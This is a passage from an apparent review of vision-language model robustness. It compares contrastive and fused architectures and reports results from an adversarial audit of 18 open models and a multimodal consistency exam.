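The comparison between ViLT and CLIP is weak evidence about architecture, because fine-tuning alone can change robustness by almost as much. On altered Flickr30K images, fine-tuning reduced TCL's performance loss from 24.2% to 10.0%, a change of 14 points, while ViLT and zero-shot CLIP differed by 15 points. A model can also combine a shared space with joint processing. TCL and ALBEF first align separate image and text vectors with a contrastive loss, then pass the features through joint layers. After fine-tuning, they lost about as much performance as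 CLIP on altered images and less on altered captions.

Qiu and colleagues call BLIP the most robust model in retrieval and suspect that its additional training in writing captions helped. BLIP lost the least performance on altered captions, 3.9% on Flickr30K and 6.6% on COCO, but it lost 9.2% on altered Flickr30K images, more than either version of CLIP. The study therefore gives no single ranking. All its shifts are synthetic, so its results provide little evidence about robustness to sketches or new photographs.

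### Attacks on 18 open models

*FusionAudit* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) audits 18 open models that answer questions about images and sorts them into three groups by how deeply they combine image and text. In the shallowest group, a small connector joins an image encoder to a language model. The middle group adds large-scale joint training, but image information still enters the language model only once. In the deepest group, image information enters at several layers, or image and text share layers from the start.

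The audit attacked models with tiny pixel changes and with wrong answers written into the picture. For each question a model had answered correctly, the audit counted a failure if any attack made the answer wrong. It began with standard attacks and then added stronger versions of both types.

| | Shallowest (4 models) | Middle (7 models) | Deepest (7 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct before any attack | 34.5% | 68.4% | 77.7% |
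| failures under standard attacks | 86.4% | 71.5% | 50.5% |
| failures after adding stronger attacks | 97.0% | 88.4% | 75.6% |
| increase | 10.6 points | 16.9 points | 25.1 points |

Models with deeper fusion failed less often, although even they lost three quarters of their correct answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues call the trend correlational because fusion depth varied along with model family, size and training data. The groups also differed in ordinary accuracy, and a model that was already barely right is probably easier to push into a mistake.

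Within the Qwen family, failures among the larger models fell from 79.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which the audit places in the middle group, to 73.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 59.5% for Qwen3.5-9B, both in the deepest group. Most of this 20-point fall was therefore between two models in the same group. That group includes different designs, so a further change in fusion may be part of the reason, but the newer model was also trained differently.

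Size had a comparable effect within a generation. The failure rate of the Qwen3.5 models fell from 78.0% with 2 billion parameters to 68.1% with 4 billion and 59.5% with 9 billion. In Google's Gemma family, models with deeper fusion did not fail less often. Gemma4-E4B, from the deepest group, had a failure rate of 88.7%, while the older Gemma3-4B and Gemma3-12B, from the middle group, had rates of 85.4% and 81.5%.

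Standard attacks missed about one in nine of the failures found in the shallowest group, one in five in the middle group and one in three in the deepest. A developer who tested with only standard attacks would therefore overestimate the advantage of deep fusion. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that standard pixel attacks work poorly on the deeper models because the attacks target the whole answer instead of focusing on the point where the answer is determined.

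Another, simpler reason for the larger increase is that the deeper models had more correct answers left to lose. Of the answers that survived the standard attacks, the stronger attacks broke roughly 78% in the shallowest group, 59% in the middle group and 51% in the deepest. By this measure, the deepest group's remaining answers were the most resistant.

Choosing a model from a single test is risky for the same reason. Gemma3-12B ranked second of the 18 models under a standard pixel attack but seventh in the full audit, and eight models moved by at least three places between the two rankings.

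Failure rates showed a clear decline with fusion depth when the attack changed pixels, but not when it added text to the image. With wrong answers pasted over the picture, the average failure rate fell from 26.5% in the shallowest group to 13.2% in the deepest, but this drop is due to one old model, BLIP-2. Without it, the shallowest group would average about 12%. When the text blended into the scene, the deepest group failed more often than the shallowest (28.2% versus 15.3%).

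Better reading may explain this reversal, since a model can't be misled by what a label says unless it can read the label. When asked to read the pasted text, the shallowest group succeeded 38.9% of the time and the deepest 81.0%. The deeper models usually still answered from the rest of the picture, which is a better defence than being unable to read the text, but they relied more on the same words when these looked like part of the scene.

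A further experiment suggests a possible mechanism. For answers that pixel changes had altered, the researchers restored the unattacked internal values in the language model's early layers, adding one layer at a time. This recovered the correct answer in 92.2% of cases in the shallowest group, 62.6% in the middle group and 25.6% in the deepest. The result is consistent with altered image information continuing to enter a deeply fused model at later layers. The experiment covered only attacks that had already succeeded, so it doesn't explain why fewer attacks succeed.

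The audit compared ways of feeding images to a language model. It included no dual encoder, so its results can't show how CLIP itself ranks against any of these models.

### The strongest current systems

None of the studies reported here gives a current large multimodal model's score on a controlled swap test such as BiSCoR-Ctrl. The nearest evidence comes from a broader test of easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026. Its 544 questions come in groups of four close variants, and 58% include an image. One question asks for the colour of a particular letter in each word of a neon sign, which requires the model to match colours to letters.

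The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, 16 correct answers in total. On this measure the same five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. If its errors were random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time. If it always failed the same 2.2% of questions, scattered over the groups, it would succeed on about 91% of groups, which is close to its actual score. Most of its errors are therefore on questions it consistently gets wrong, so asking again would rarely help. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from inconsistent answers.

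An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models to visual perception, and a second judge put the figure at 72%. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects made up 23%. The nine best models were consistent on 83% to 97% of the text-only groups but on 64% to 89% of the groups with images.

Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistent score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. If the model's internal representation of a picture omits or misplaces a detail, longer reasoning may not recover it. This explanation would apply both to models with a separate encoder and to monolithic ones.

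These error rates are higher than everyday use would produce, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model from a panel had failed it. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one attempt, but nobody measured how consistently they would answer the variants, so the 86% is not a measured shortfall from human performance.

The exam also doesn't measure the effect of architecture, because Kelly and colleagues do not relate scores to how each model combines image and text. Scores can change greatly between neighbouring releases. Claude Fable 5.1 was consistent on 30.5% of the visual groups and Claude Fable 5.2 on 62.4%. Anyone comparing designs using models from different dates could easily mistake general progress for an effect of fusion.

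### Questions without a matched experiment

Some related evidence exists on each of the main questions about shared spaces and monolithic models, but none of the studies reported here answers any of them with matched training.

| Question | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Does adding a contrastive loss make a given architecture more robust to natural shifts? | Shukor and colleagues | a contrastive version of each model, and shifted tests |
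| Does one network handle new pairings of class and style as well as a dual encoder? | Kempf and colleagues | a monolithic model trained on the same pictures |
| Does joint processing still bind better after equal pretraining? | Pearson and colleagues | the same pretraining data for both designs |
| Does deeper fusion itself reduce failures under attack? | Zhang, Li and colleagues | models that differ only in fusion, and a dual encoder |

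The first gap may be the easiest to narrow, because Shukor and colleagues already have pairs of models with matched data and computation. Testing these models on sketches, unusual backgrounds and swapped captions would need no new pretraining, and would show whether a separate encoder affects robustness or binding. Measuring the effect of the shared space would need new training runs with the contrastive loss.
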